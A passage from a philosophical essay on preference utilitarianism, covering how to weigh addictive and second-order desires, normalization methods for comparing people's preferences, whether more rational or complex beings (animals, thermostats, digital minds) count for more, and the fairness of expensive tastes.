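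Heathwood prefers to keep the summative theory and ask whether the drug appeals to the person taking it, which Parfit does not specify. If Mira takes it only because she feels driven to, without any enthusiasm, Heathwood would not count the desire, and the injections would do her no good. If she loves the drug, he accepts that the injections benefit her, even if she wishes she were not addicted. Because Parfit's drug has no side effects, doesn't require increasing doses, and doesn't interfere with her work or friendships, Heathwood compares the offer to introducing someone to a new food or hobby.

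This comparison assumes that we benefit people by giving them new desires and then satisfying them. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* argues against this with an example adapted from Richard Arneson. A pill would make a happily married philosopher abandon his spouse, friends and career, and want only to read about science. He would satisfy more of his desires overall, but he doesn't want to take it. The essay concludes that taking the pill would be worse for him, and defends "preference-affecting" views, on which we have reason to satisfy people's preferences but no reason to create preferences in order to satisfy them.

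On one such view, we count only preferences that will exist whatever we decide. Mira's craving would exist only if she took the drug, so satisfying it can't be a reason to take it. If she already wishes not to be an addict, that wish would be a reason to refuse. But the view also implies that introducing her to a hobby she would love does her no good in itself. The essay mentions and rejects a compromise that counts new preferences but requires the gain to exceed some threshold. None of these views gives us a reason to discount the ten desires Mira already has.

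### Wanting to want something

Richard Kraut suggests handling addictions by giving special weight to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. In a strict version of this proposal, a desire counts only if the person wants to have it. Mira doesn't want to crave the drug, so c is 0 for her craving.

Heathwood objects that the strict version excludes much more than addictions. Suppose Mira has thought about whether she wants to be someone who writes and someone who sings, but has never asked herself this about her other eight desires. Those eight would all get a c of 0, including her desire for her brother to stay sober. A dog's desire for someone to remove a thorn from its paw would get no weight, and neither would any desire of a person whose mental disability prevents them from forming second-order desires.

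A milder rule would exclude only desires that a person wants not to have. It would still count the dog's desire to be rid of the thorn and all ten of Mira's desires. But people can want to lose a desire because someone taught them to be ashamed of it. Suppose a man's parents taught him that loving other men is sinful. He wishes he didn't want a relationship with a man, although he would be happy in one. The milder rule gives his desire no weight, so it implies that the relationship would do him no good in itself.

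We could instead treat a second-order desire as one more desire with its own strength. The man's desire for a relationship would then count in full, and so would his wish to be rid of it. But in Parfit's case, Mira would still gain 6 a day. To reach the verdict its defenders want, her second-order desire has to cancel the craving rather than just compete with it. It is hard to see why a second-order desire should always do this, especially when the person has it only out of shame.

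### One desire against ten

These theories concern how well each person's life goes. To decide who gets the hall, we also need to compare Chris with Mira.

Plain addition gives a tie, because letting either Chris or Mira have the hall satisfies a desire of strength 10. Mira's other nine desires contribute the same amount whoever gets it.

Range normalization, also called the zero-one rule, rescales each person's scores so that their worst outcome is 0 and their best is 1. Chris's scores run from 0 to 10, so we divide his strengths by 10, and his tower gets a weight of 1. Mira's run from 0, if she gets nothing, to 100, if she gets all ten things. We divide her strengths by 100, so the choir gets a weight of 0.1, and Chris gets the hall.

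Variance normalization rescales the scores by how much they typically vary. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Suppose each desire has a 50% chance of being satisfied, independently of the others. Chris scores either 0 or 10. Both are 5 away from his mean of 5, so his variance is 25 and his standard deviation is 5. Each of Mira's ten desires also has a variance of 25. Variances of independent quantities add up, so her total variance is 250 and her standard deviation is √250, or about 15.8.

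We then divide the strength of each person's desires by that person's standard deviation. Chris's tower gets 10/5 = 2 and Mira's choir gets 10/15.8 = 0.63, which is about 0.32, or 1/√10, of the tower's weight. In general, if someone has n independent desires of equal strength, each gets 1/n of the weight of a single-minded person's desire under range normalization, and 1/√n under variance normalization.

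Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord discuss these methods and two others in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. One equalizes the average gap between any two outcomes, and the other the average distance from the median outcome. The table applies all of them to Chris and Mira.

| Rule | Weight of one of Mira's desires, if Chris's is 1 | How many of Mira's desires it takes to outweigh Chris's |
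|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1 | 2 |
| Range | 0.10 | all ten only tie |
| Average gap between outcomes | 0.28 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 4 |
| Average distance from the median | 0.41 | 3 |

The choice of method matters more when the desires differ in strength. Suppose the choir has strength 10 and Mira's other nine desires each have strength 1. Range normalization divides each strength by their sum, 19, so the choir gets about half the tower's weight. Under variance normalization, the choir gets 0.96 of the tower's weight, because variance depends on the squares of the strengths and the small desires add little.

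### What the figures assume

The range figure assumes that Mira could have all ten things at once. If she has time for only five, her best outcome is 50, and each of her desires gets a fifth of the weight of Chris's instead of a tenth.

The variance figure depends on probabilities. Mira might have an even chance of recovering from an illness, and get all ten things if she recovers and none if she doesn't. Her possible scores are then 0 and 100, with a standard deviation of 50, so each desire again gets a tenth of Chris's weight. If instead only the choir is in doubt and her other nine desires are each 99% certain to come true, her scores vary much less and the choir gets 0.86 of Chris's weight.

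More oddly, variance normalization can give a desire more weight when extra conditions make it harder to satisfy. Suppose Chris will accept only a very particular tower, and just one in a hundred of the possible outcomes includes it. His standard deviation falls to about 1, so his desire gets five times as much weight as before.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid some of these shifts by using the probabilities someone would assign before having any evidence, which stay the same as people learn more. To compare people, they would use a single set of probabilities for everyone. Mira's luck would then not change her weight, but someone would still have to choose those probabilities.

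We also have to decide whether to normalize over everything that could happen to Chris and Mira or only over the decision at hand. If we consider only the decision about the hall, each of them has one good outcome and one bad one, and both range and variance normalization give a tie. Mira's desires count for less only if we normalize over her whole life.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these the broad and narrow approaches, and prefer the broad one. The narrow approach treats every decision as equally important to everyone who has a preference about it. Omar's brother-in-law, who cares only about the parking, would have as much say in the choice of treatment as Omar. The narrow approach can also rank options in a cycle, because with only two options it gives everyone who isn't indifferent the same weight, which makes it a majority vote. Suppose three friends rank their holidays as follows: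 city, beach, mountains; beach, mountains, city; mountains, city, beach. A majority prefers the city to the beach, the beach to the mountains, and the mountains to the city.

### The case for giving everyone an equal say

Economists have tried to derive range normalization from general principles. Kenneth Arrow proposed conditions for combining individual rankings into a collective one, and proved that no method meets them all. One of them says that the collective ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. (It is also called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns groups, unlike the rule that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested.)

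Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, quote an argument that we must drop this condition if we want to compare how strongly people prefer things. To find out how much Mira wants the choir, we need to know how she ranks it against things other than the tower, such as finishing her novel. Dhillon and Mertens weaken Arrow's conditions, mainly by letting the collective ranking respond to the intensity of preferences, and prove that only one method satisfies the weakened conditions. That method rescales everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds them up.

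The proof starts from each person's preferences over gambles, which do not show whether Mira wants the choir as much as Chris wants his tower. If the two desires really are equally strong, the method cannot use that fact.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue for variance normalization. They are mainly interested in how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is true, but they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They want to give each theory or person an equal say, and they offer two ways to make this precise.

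The first is geometric. We treat a person's scores for all the outcomes as the coordinates of a point. People who don't care what happens give every outcome the same score, so their points lie on a single line. The further someone's point is from that line, the more say they have. If we measure distance in the ordinary way, giving everyone an equal say means equalizing the standard deviation. If we measure it by the largest difference in any coordinate, an equal say means equalizing the range.

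The second borrows the idea of voting power. Suppose we give someone slightly more weight without knowing what everyone else wants. We should expect the resulting decisions to be better by that person's standards, and variance normalization makes this expected improvement the same for everyone. If we care only about how likely the extra weight is to change a decision, we should equalize the average gap between outcomes instead.

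They also object that range normalization gives too much power to theories that sort everything into two categories. Chris's desires work this way, because he either gets his tower or doesn't. Mira almost never reaches either end of her range. If she has even odds of getting each of the ten things she wants, her chance of getting all of them is 1 in 1,024, as is her chance of getting none, and she will get between three and seven 89% of the time. Range normalization scales down all her desires because of outcomes that hardly ever happen.

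Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an account of the search for a method, says that in a certain sense the work failed. It also notes that any method of this kind can be manipulated by lying unless it lets one person dictate the outcome. Under range normalization, Mira could give her choir ten times the weight by convincing everyone that she cared about nothing else.

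### Whether the comparison has an answer

Normalization may be the only way to compare people if all we know is what each of them prefers. Hausman thinks this counts against the preference-satisfaction theory. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, summarizes Hausman's argument as follows: the zero-one rule is the only way to compare people's preferences, the rule is unfair, and we should reject any theory of well-being that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

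The rule can seem unfair. Suppose Chris would be mildly disappointed without a tower and mildly pleased with one, while Mira's life could go anywhere from misery to joy. The rule treats the distance between his worst and best outcomes as equal to hers. A preference theorist could object that this example relies on how Chris and Mira feel, which isn't part of the theory. But without feelings, it is unclear what could make one person's range larger than another's.

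Weintraub argues that Hausman's case for the first step fails, and that the third step, if correct, would also undermine other plausible theories of the good. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the first step because there are other ways to compare people, such as variance normalization, which requires a set of probabilities as well as each person's preferences. But if there are several methods, preferences alone do not determine whether Mira's choir should get 0.1 or 0.32.

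Another approach is to ask people to compare lives other than their own. Economists and philosophers call the resulting preferences extended preferences. Someone might prefer being Mira, with Mira's desires and no hall, to being Chris, with Chris's desire and no tower. Greaves and Lederman think such preferences make sense, because we understand the claim that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus even though he will never have the choice.

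But people disagree about which life is worse. Someone who loves variety will probably think it worse to be Chris without his tower, because he has nothing left. A Buddhist monk might think it worse to be Mira, because she has so many ways to be disappointed. According to Greaves and Lederman, this leaves the theory with three options, all bad. It can combine everyone's answers into a ranking that fails to respect people's preferences about their own lives. It can compare two lives only when everyone agrees, but then one well-informed person who thinks education makes a life worse would stop us from saying that it makes a life better. Or it can require all rational and informed people to agree, but then we can't work out what Robert would rationally prefer without also considering Sarah, even if he doesn't care about her.

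Greaves and Lederman suggest that preference theorists look elsewhere. Some might rely on the structure of each person's ranking, as normalization does. In one simple version, we count how many places an outcome moves a person up their own list. If tied outcomes share a place, getting the hall moves Chris and Mira up one place each, so we are back to a tie. Others might hold that one person's desire can simply be stronger than another's. We often talk this way, for example when we say that one child wants the last scoop of ice cream more than another does. Greaves and Lederman think this approach is as promising as the structural one, but few people have explored it.

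### A discount or an equal share

Whether Mira's lower weight is a discount depends on what the original strengths meant. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes that normalization might serve. One is to show how people's preferences really compare. If that is the purpose, giving Mira's desires the same strength as Chris's was a mistake, and correcting it is not a discount. Another is to put preferences on a common scale fairly when there is no fact about how they compare. The lower weight isn't a discount then either, because there was no equality to depart from.

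The third purpose is to limit the influence of people whose preferences would otherwise dominate, such as a "utility monster", a being with desires so strong that satisfying it always outweighs satisfying everyone else. Here the strengths are comparable, and we deliberately give some desires less weight than others that are equally strong. If Mira wants the choir as much as Chris wants his tower, giving her desire a weight of 0.1 or 0.32 discounts it, because Chris and Mira should have the same total influence. The discount doesn't imply that she is a lesser kind of agent, which is a separate question about the agent multiplier.

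This reason doesn't apply equally well to every decision. Suppose Chris has lost interest in dominoes and is in the hospital, where all he wants is for his pain to stop. Mira is in the next bed and wants her pain to stop just as much, along with nine other things. There is only one dose of painkiller. Plain addition gives a tie, so a nurse could toss a coin. Range normalization gives Chris's desire for relief ten times as much weight as Mira's, and variance normalization about three times as much. If the two desires really are equally strong, it would be absurd to leave Mira in pain because she also wants other things.

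Plain addition does worse if Mira and Chris are both drowning and we can save only one. If each would otherwise get everything they want, saving Mira is worth 100 and saving Chris is worth 10. Most people would deny that her claim to rescue is ten times as strong as his. Range normalization makes the two rescues equally valuable, while variance normalization still favors Mira by about three to one. But we may not need normalization to avoid the ten-to-one result. Someone who thinks that claims don't depend on the sum of a person's desires can say that Chris and Mira have equal claims to rescue, even though Mira has more to lose.

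An equal total makes more sense when people share control over something, as the villagers do with their hall. Even there, Chris may not need the extra weight. Under plain addition, his desire already counts as much as Mira's in the only decision he cares about. She has a say in nine other matters, but he has no preference about them, so he loses nothing when she gets her way.

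## Whether more rational or more complex agents count for more

An unequal agent multiplier discounts everything an agent wants, so it implies something about the agent itself. Normalization can lower the weight of Mira's desires without any such implication. Defenders of unequal multipliers usually appeal to how rational an agent is or how complex its mind is.

### Thermostats, aliens and blades of grass

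Tomasik asks whether a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees Celsius prefers the room to be at that temperature, and whether opening a window violates that preference. He would probably rather thwart ten million thermostats than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds, which puts each thermostat at less than a ten-millionth of the mouse's weight. He still gives the thermostat some weight because he sees no sharp line between the two. Like a thermostat, a mouse uses sensors and acts to keep itself in balance, but it also has memories and feelings, which in his view raise its weight by degrees.

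Even tiny weights can add up to a large total when there are enough agents. A person's gut contains trillions of bacteria, which also respond to their surroundings. If each counted a ten-millionth as much as a mouse, ten trillion of them would count as much as a million mice. Tomasik worries that plants and bacteria might dominate the sum if we made no adjustment for what brains can do. He also mentions that we could count only the preferences of agents that meet a minimum level of complexity.

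A complex agent can want something simple. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) describes an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. If the man would still choose this life when fully informed, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him.

Suppose the man slips on a wet lawn and breaks his ankle. His pain surely matters as much as anyone else's. Someone who considers his hobby worthless might set c at 0 for his desire to count grass, but this would be no reason to lower his multiplier, because a lower multiplier would also discount his desire for the pain to stop.

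Tomasik's aliens, who want only to compute digits of pi, are in a similar position. He admits that caring about their goal may seem preposterous, but some things humans value seem no less absurd to him, and we would care about the digits too if we were those aliens. If one of them loses a page of its work, we might ask how much it wanted those digits and whether it feels anything like disappointment. Knowing that its goal is simple doesn't answer either question.

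### What complexity stands in for

According to Tomasik, a digital thermostat might have more weight than a bond between two atoms partly because it has a small computer, a display and buttons. But it would be strange if adding more menus and a weather forecast made opening the window a greater wrong to the thermostat. *Complexity is a cop-out*, an essay sympathetic to preference-based views, makes the same point with a Rube Goldberg machine, which performs a simple task in a needlessly elaborate way. We have no reason to think that such a machine matters more because it is elaborate.

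The essay distinguishes two things people might mean when they say that a thermostat is too simple to matter. The first is that complexity itself makes a preference matter, a view that, according to the essay, probably no philosopher holds. The second is that a preference matters because of some other property that only complex systems have. Anyone who means this has to name the property and explain why it is important. It isn't enough that everyone we already care about has it. In the essay's example, Helmut grew up among blue-eyed people and ignores the welfare of the first brown-eyed person he meets, because everyone he has ever valued had blue eyes.

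The example of companies also suggests that complexity is a proxy for something else. A large company pursues profit using more stored information and more elaborate plans than any of its employees could alone. Tomasik considers whether preference utilitarians should care about companies apart from the people in them. He doesn't, though he isn't sure he would still feel this way on reflection. He is more inclined to care about aliens that have no conscious experience, perhaps because he can more easily imagine being one. If so, his concern has little to do with how complex the aliens are.

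Consciousness is the most obvious candidate for the missing property. If a creature either has experiences or doesn't, we should presumably set m at 0 for the thermostat and at 1 for the mouse, Mira and any alien that can feel. If consciousness comes in degrees, a more conscious creature may feel its pains and cravings more vividly, but this is a difference in strength and belongs in s. It might also be aware of more things at once, but it is hard to see why someone's toothache should matter more because she is aware of other things too.

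Some people deny that only conscious preferences count. Tomasik recounts a conversation with a friend who could not see how something that feels nothing could be more valuable than a rock. He replied that what such an agent wants is valuable to the agent, even if not to the friend. If he is right, we need some other reason to ignore the thermostat, or we have to give it a little weight. *Complexity is a cop-out* doesn't offer such a reason. It suggests that the natural way to identify what matters is to point to our own experience, but it also leans toward illusionism, the view that conscious experience as we usually think of it is an illusion, and says that an illusionist may not be able to do this.

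### Stronger interests and weightier interests

Peter Singer argues for equal consideration of interests, the principle that comparable interests count equally no matter whose they are. On this view, a dog's pain matters as much as an equal pain in a human. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan calls views like this unitarian because they recognize only one level of moral status. The essay summarizes his book *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), which defends a hierarchy in which people count for more than animals and some animals count for more than others.

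Singer can still favor people in many cases, because people often have more at stake. Suppose Ruth and her dog are both hurt in a storm at sea, and the boat has one dose of painkiller. Each wants the pain to stop at strength 10. Ruth also wants, at strength 6, to complete the voyage she has dreamed about, which she can't do in this much pain. With m at 1 for both, giving her the dose is worth 16 and giving it to the dog is worth 10.

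If the boat is beyond repair and the voyage is over, equal consideration gives a tie. Someone who sets the dog's multiplier at 0.5 will still favor Ruth, by 10 to 5. The two views recommend opposite choices if the dog is in worse pain. If its pain has strength 15, the dog should get the dose on Singer's view, but with the lower multiplier its pain counts as only 7.5 and Ruth gets the dose. The dog could easily be worse off, since Ruth can tell herself that a rescue boat will arrive in the morning.

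So a sophisticated agent may have more interests or stronger ones, and the inner sum already includes this. Kagan also claims that an equal interest counts for more when a person has it. Nicolas Delon, who rejects this kind of hierarchy, objects that this counts the same thing twice. Our obligations to an animal may depend on how well or badly its life can go, but we can't then use the same capacity to decide how much its interests count. Ruth's ability to plan a voyage already gave her the additional 6, so if it also halves the dog's weight, it affects the result twice.

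A defender of hierarchy could base the multiplier on something that hasn't affected the strength of anyone's interests, such as the ability to deliberate. This would avoid double counting, but they would have to explain why the ability to deliberate makes a broken rib matter more.

Kagan observes that the features that give creatures moral standing come in degrees. He argues that, unless something special prevents it, we should expect creatures with more of these features to count for more. A unitarian can accept that the features come in degrees but question whether having more of them makes a creature count for more. The ability to feel pain may explain why a creature's pain matters at all, without implying that pain matters more in a creature that can also feel nostalgia.

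Kagan also argues for hierarchy on the grounds that it avoids various absurd conclusions. One of his complaints about unitarianism is that it demands too much of us. There are a great many cold and hungry mice, and if their interests counted equally, we might have to spend most of what we have on them. *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?* (2020), a review of his book, rejects this complaint, along with his view that moral standing ultimately rests on agency. The complaint seems weak as an argument about status. Giving equal weight to strangers in distant countries might also cost us most of what we have, and people who object to this rarely say that strangers matter less. They usually say that there is a limit to how much anyone must give up, and that limit could apply to mice too.

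Kagan doesn't intend this to excuse how people treat animals now, which he calls a moral horror. An animal with a low multiplier can still have interests that easily outweigh ours. If a hen's desire to escape a cage has strength 50 and her multiplier is 0.1, her desire counts for 5, which still outweighs a shopper's desire of strength 1 for cheaper eggs.

### Scaling people by how rational they are

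If a gap in rationality justifies a lower weight for dogs, smaller gaps should justify smaller reductions among people. Suppose we set Lena's multiplier at 1 and Ron's at 0.8 because he reasons less well. If Ron has a toothache of strength 10 and Lena has one of strength 9, a dentist with time for one patient should see Lena, because Ron's pain counts as only 8. We wouldn't accept this from a dentist, since Ron's confusion about medicines has nothing to do with his tooth.

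We would also have to decide what to measure. If m depended on how rational someone is at the moment, a surgeon's headache would matter less at the end of a night shift than at the start. If it depended on consistency, a thermostat would score higher than Omar, who reverses his choices when someone rewords the question. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects often broke rules they had endorsed, and it would be silly to conclude that their headaches matter less.

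A more plausible measure is the capacity to reason, rather than how well someone uses it on a given day. On this measure, bad choices are weak evidence that someone's preferences should count for less. Ron, Paul and Omar all have the capacity to weigh reasons and change their minds.

*Superhuman Moral Standing* observes that we don't normally think more rational people deserve greater moral consideration, or that people with turbulent emotional lives deserve more than calmer people. The second observation is awkward for preference utilitarians, who give more weight to stronger feelings if these reflect stronger preferences. But they can at least say that the calmer person has less at stake. Someone who weights preferences by rationality has to give Ron's less weight than Lena's even when he has just as much at stake.

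Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He mostly replies that differences among ordinary adults are trivial compared with the difference between a person and a fly, so we may be justified in disregarding them. This reply might be adequate for two patients at the dentist, but small differences add up when many people are involved. Suppose a government is choosing between two regions of a million people each, and people in one region have an average multiplier of 0.99. The sum would count that region as if it had 10,000 fewer people.

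### Beings more rational than us

The same reasoning could make human interests count for less than those of other beings. Suppose a being has a multiplier of 100 because its capacities are far beyond ours. Its headache, at strength 2, would count as 200 and outweigh Ruth's desire to keep her leg, at strength 100. Kagan accepts that such beings could have a higher status than people, and finds the possibility humbling but not unacceptable.

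Philosophers have discussed this possibility in connection with human enhancement, the use of drugs or genetic technology to improve people's abilities. They use the term "post-persons" for beings with a higher moral status than persons. In *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, Wilson (2012) reports David DeGrazia's argument that post-persons would be as justified in ranking themselves above us as we are in ranking ourselves above animals. Nicholas Agar argues that enhancement could produce post-persons and that it would be wrong to create them. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to Agar's first claim but disputes the second.

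Disliking the conclusion doesn't refute the argument, since a dog might also dislike Kagan's hierarchy if it could understand it. But the case is a useful test of whether people believe that moral weight increases with cleverness or only that humans rank highest. Someone who thinks that a headache should not count for more than Ruth's leg, however clever the being with the headache, has a reason to doubt that her dog's pain should count half as much because the dog is less clever.

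Equal consideration would protect Ruth from the multiplier, but she could still be outweighed by beings with more at stake. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, distinguish super-patients, whose moral status exceeds ours, from super-beneficiaries, which get more well-being than we do from the same resources, and focus on super-beneficiaries. Engineers could give a digital mind preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Unusually strong preferences are harder to make sense of. Normalization would mostly stop them from dominating, but might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Digital minds could also outnumber us, since software is easy to copy. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this conflates one mind outweighing a human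 with many minds doing so collectively. A million copies with ordinary desires would together outweigh Ruth, as would a million people.

### Why the line should fall where it does

Rawls argues that people are owed equal justice even though their abilities differ. Everyone who has at least a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good qualifies, and having more of that capacity makes no difference. He compares this to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside even though some are closer to the center.

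Giving equal weight to everyone above a threshold would block discounts among most adults, and it would stop superior beings from claiming a higher status on the same basis. But we would need a reason to put the threshold at one level rather than another. Suppose we measure the relevant capacity from 0 to 100, then give everyone at 50 or above a multiplier of 1 and everyone below 50 a multiplier of 0.3. A creature at 49 has almost the same capacity as one at 50, yet its pain would count for less than a third as much.

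A common reply is that the line is vague, like the line between short and tall, but that there are still clear cases on either side. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that this misses the objection. If the line is merely vague, we can keep the theory and be cautious with creatures near the line. But if we have no good reason to put the line near 50 rather than near 30, being cautious around 50 doesn't give us one, and the theory itself has to change.

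The paper proposes making the step at the line small and letting larger differences in status depend mainly on distance from it. A creature at 49 might then get a status of 0.95, and one at 10 might get 0.2. This removes the sudden drop but makes equality above the line harder to defend. If the difference between 10 and 49 matters so much, we need a reason why the difference between 55 and 94 doesn't matter at all. The paper concludes that there is no principled way to hold both that all persons are equal and that persons have a much higher status than animals, and it gives up the second claim.

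Kagan tries to keep both. He suggests we should judge moral rules by how well they would work for people with our limited knowledge and motivation. If there were a hundred levels of status, we would constantly put creatures in the wrong one, so he expects the best rules to have about half a dozen at most. One level might cover persons, another dogs, pigs and parrots, and another insects and spiders. We would usually go by species, with exceptions for obvious cases, such as a golden retriever that takes a miraculous vitamin and starts to write poetry. With so few levels, all ordinary adults would have the same status.

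This explains why we should treat one another as equals, but only if we are bad at judging differences between people. Kagan concedes that there could be more levels if we were better judges, though he thinks it very unlikely that ordinary adults would ever occupy more than one. If an easy and reliable test of reasoning ability became available, it is not clear why he should still think so. Most people who believe that Ron and Lena are equals would not think they first needed to know how accurate the test was.

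Rawls uses his line to decide who is owed equal justice, which is a question about claims, and this makes the line easier to defend. Similarly, Allen Buchanan bases the status of persons on the ability to give and respond to reasons, which lets people hold one another accountable. It makes sense for such an ability to have a minimum, because once two people can make an agreement and hold each other to it, the better reasoner is not more of a party to it than the other. A similar minimum might explain why Ruth has authority over her own voyage and her dog does not, since this authority depends on how we should respect rational agency.

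But the ability to make agreements doesn't obviously affect how much a toothache matters. People with very severe cognitive impairments may fall below any minimum of this kind. Kagan thinks they count for less than other people, but for more than animals with similar abilities because they could have been persons. He admits that most of us will find this difficult to accept, at least at first. Anyone who uses the minimum only to settle claims and authority can avoid this conclusion. A man with advanced dementia may no longer be able to sign a contract or decide where to live, but his toothache can still count in full.

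## Preferences that are costly for others to satisfy

Even if everyone's preferences get the same multiplier, some people need far more than others to get what they want. Sam and Vera are equally healthy and share an income of 100 units a week. Sam likes beans on toast and is content with 20 units, while Vera likes elaborate meals made from rare ingredients and needs 80 to be as content. She isn't confused about anything, and her dinners matter as much to her as his do to him. But giving her 80 units leaves him with 20, a quarter of her share.

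### Two kinds of equal shares

Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, distinguishes two theories of how to treat people as equals. Equality of welfare requires us to transfer resources between people until no further transfer would make their welfare more equal, while equality of resources requires us to continue until no further transfer would make their shares more equal. Sam gets 20 units and Vera gets 80 under equality of welfare, and they get 50 each under equality of resources.

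We can compare both theories with the preference utilitarian's sum. Suppose Sam's and Vera's welfare each rises at a constant rate with money until they are content at level 10, after which more money adds nothing. Suppose also that a 10 means the same for both, so we don't need normalization. Until Sam is content, a unit of money raises his welfare four times as much as it would raise Vera's. The table shows the results with 100 units and, after a pay cut, with 60. Sam's figure comes first in each pair.

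| Goal | Shares of 100 | Welfare | Shares of 60 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of welfare | 20 and 80 | 10 and 10 | 12 and 48 | 6 and 6 |
| Equality of resources | 50 and 50 | 10 and 6.25 | 30 and 30 | 10 and 3.75 |
| Largest total welfare | 20 and 80 | 10 and 10 | 20 and 40 | 10 and 5 |

With 100 units, maximizing the sum gives Vera 80, because Sam has no use for more than 20. With 60, Sam still gets his 20 and Vera gets the remaining 40. Although m, c and s are not lowered for her, she loses out because the same help does less for her, as it does for Ron, who tends not to finish his pills.

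Equality of resources is harder to defend when there are 100 units of money, since Sam keeps 30 he has no use for. Its defenders have to say that Vera has no claim to those 30 units even though they would do her good.

Dworkin begins his case with a rich man writing his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, a third wants a costly career in politics, a fourth is a sculptor who works in expensive materials, and a fifth is a poet with humble needs. Equality of welfare favors giving a larger share to any child who needs it to be as well off as the others. Dworkin thinks the blind child has a fair claim to a larger share, and that most people would deny that the playboy has one. He places the politician and the sculptor somewhere in between.

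Dworkin also doubts that we can work out what people are owed from how successful they think their lives are. Suppose a man and a woman have equal resources and enjoy their days equally. The man believes that with enough money he could explain the origin of the universe, so he thinks his life is only a small fraction as good as it could be. The woman has no comparable dream and thinks her life is nearly as good as it could be. We seem to have no reason to take money from her so that he can feel slightly closer to his dream. Dworkin explains this by saying that people can reasonably regret not having a fair share of resources, but not the lack of an unfairly large one. If Dworkin is right, we need to know what a fair share is before we can say whose disappointment calls for help.

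### Responsibility for one's ends

In *Social unity and primary goods*, Rawls considers a similar pair, one of whom is satisfied with milk, bread and beans while the other is miserable without fine wine and exotic food. He would compare their shares of primary goods, the things citizens need whatever their aims, such as basic liberties, a free choice of occupation, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. If they have equal incomes, getting less satisfaction from hers does not give the second person a complaint.

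Rawls defends this by dividing responsibility between society, which has to provide everyone with a fair share of primary goods, and individuals, who have to adjust their aims to the share they can expect. Vera had some part in forming her tastes, and Rawls would presume that Sam formed his with what he could afford in mind. It would be unfair to cut Sam's income to protect Vera from the results of her lack of foresight.

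This argument works only if people can revise their ends in light of what they can expect. Rawls also thinks we need workable public standards for comparing people and a society whose members at least implicitly accept this view of themselves. He sets aside special medical needs, so the argument doesn't cover someone who needs an expensive diet because her kidneys are failing.

Rawls limits this to questions of justice. He notes that on birthdays we give people things we know they want, so Vera's friends can buy her saffron simply because she loves it. He also does not intend shares of primary goods to measure how satisfied people are. He can therefore agree that Vera is worse off than Sam when they have 50 units each, and deny only that anyone owes her the difference.

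Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, finds it hard to reconcile Rawls's view that people should pay for their expensive tastes with what he says about effort. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls declines to reward people for trying harder, because their abilities and opportunities influence how hard they try and we can't tell how much of the effort is to their own credit. But people are also only partly responsible for their tastes. Cohen asks why they should then get no reward for their effort but pay the full cost of their expensive tastes.

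### A monument or a meal

A strong preference can support only a weak claim even when satisfying it demands no more of others than satisfying other preferences does. Cohen quotes an example from Scanlon's essay on urgency, in which a man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with the monument, but thinks it is weaker than a claim to help with getting enough to eat. He assumes that both kinds of help would demand the same sacrifice from others, so the size of the sacrifice can't explain the difference.

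Suppose the man wants his monument at strength 10, a second man wants enough to eat at strength 8, and a volunteer has time to satisfy only one of them. To maximize total preference satisfaction, she should help build the monument. On Scanlon's view, the hungry man has the stronger claim on her. This is compatible with the monument doing the builder more good than food would do the hungry man, as it would if a preference-satisfaction theory is true.

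Scanlon relies on the premise that we should assess claims by a standard people share, regardless of what each claimant values most. In a passage Rawls quotes, Scanlon suggests that people might construct this standard for the purposes of moral argument, and that it would be useful because people with different preferences could all accept it. For example, the volunteer may not believe in the builder's god, but she can accept that hunger matters because she knows what it is like to be hungry.

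Scanlon also considers whether preferences are a poor basis for claims because people have too much control over them. He rejects this explanation because he thinks a strong interest supports the same claim whether someone took it up deliberately or drifted into it through chance encounters. He instead emphasizes that the person might never have had the interest, which he thinks shows that it is of peripheral importance from an objective point of view.

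This seems unfair to people with unusual values. Someone who cares most about food and health has a strong claim to help with what he cares about most, while the builder has a strong claim only to something he would gladly give up. Religion is an awkward case for Scanlon, because he thinks people have an especially urgent claim to practice theirs without interference, even though many people have no religion. He suggests that religion or something like it has a central place in anyone's life. Cohen asks in what way it has to be like religion. If it has to matter as much to the person, Scanlon has gone back to measuring claims by the strength of preferences. If it has to be like religion in some other way, Cohen can't see what in every normal life would qualify.

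The unfairness is smaller if people can use the help for their own ends. A volunteer who cooks for the builder can only feed him, but if the builder gets the price of a decent diet in cash, he can live on porridge and spend the rest on stone. This is an advantage of including income among the primary goods, as Rawls does. A shared standard determines how much people get, and they decide what to spend it on. The builder may still have to settle for a smaller monument, but anyone whose plans cost more than their share has to scale them back too.

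### Tastes people cannot help

Cohen thinks egalitarians should try to remove disadvantages that people suffer through brute luck, meaning bad luck that doesn't result from a risk they could have avoided. He and Dworkin would both refuse extra money to Louis, a character of Dworkin's who has trained himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Dworkin would refuse because Louis is asking for more than a fair share of resources, and Cohen because Louis chose to develop his taste.

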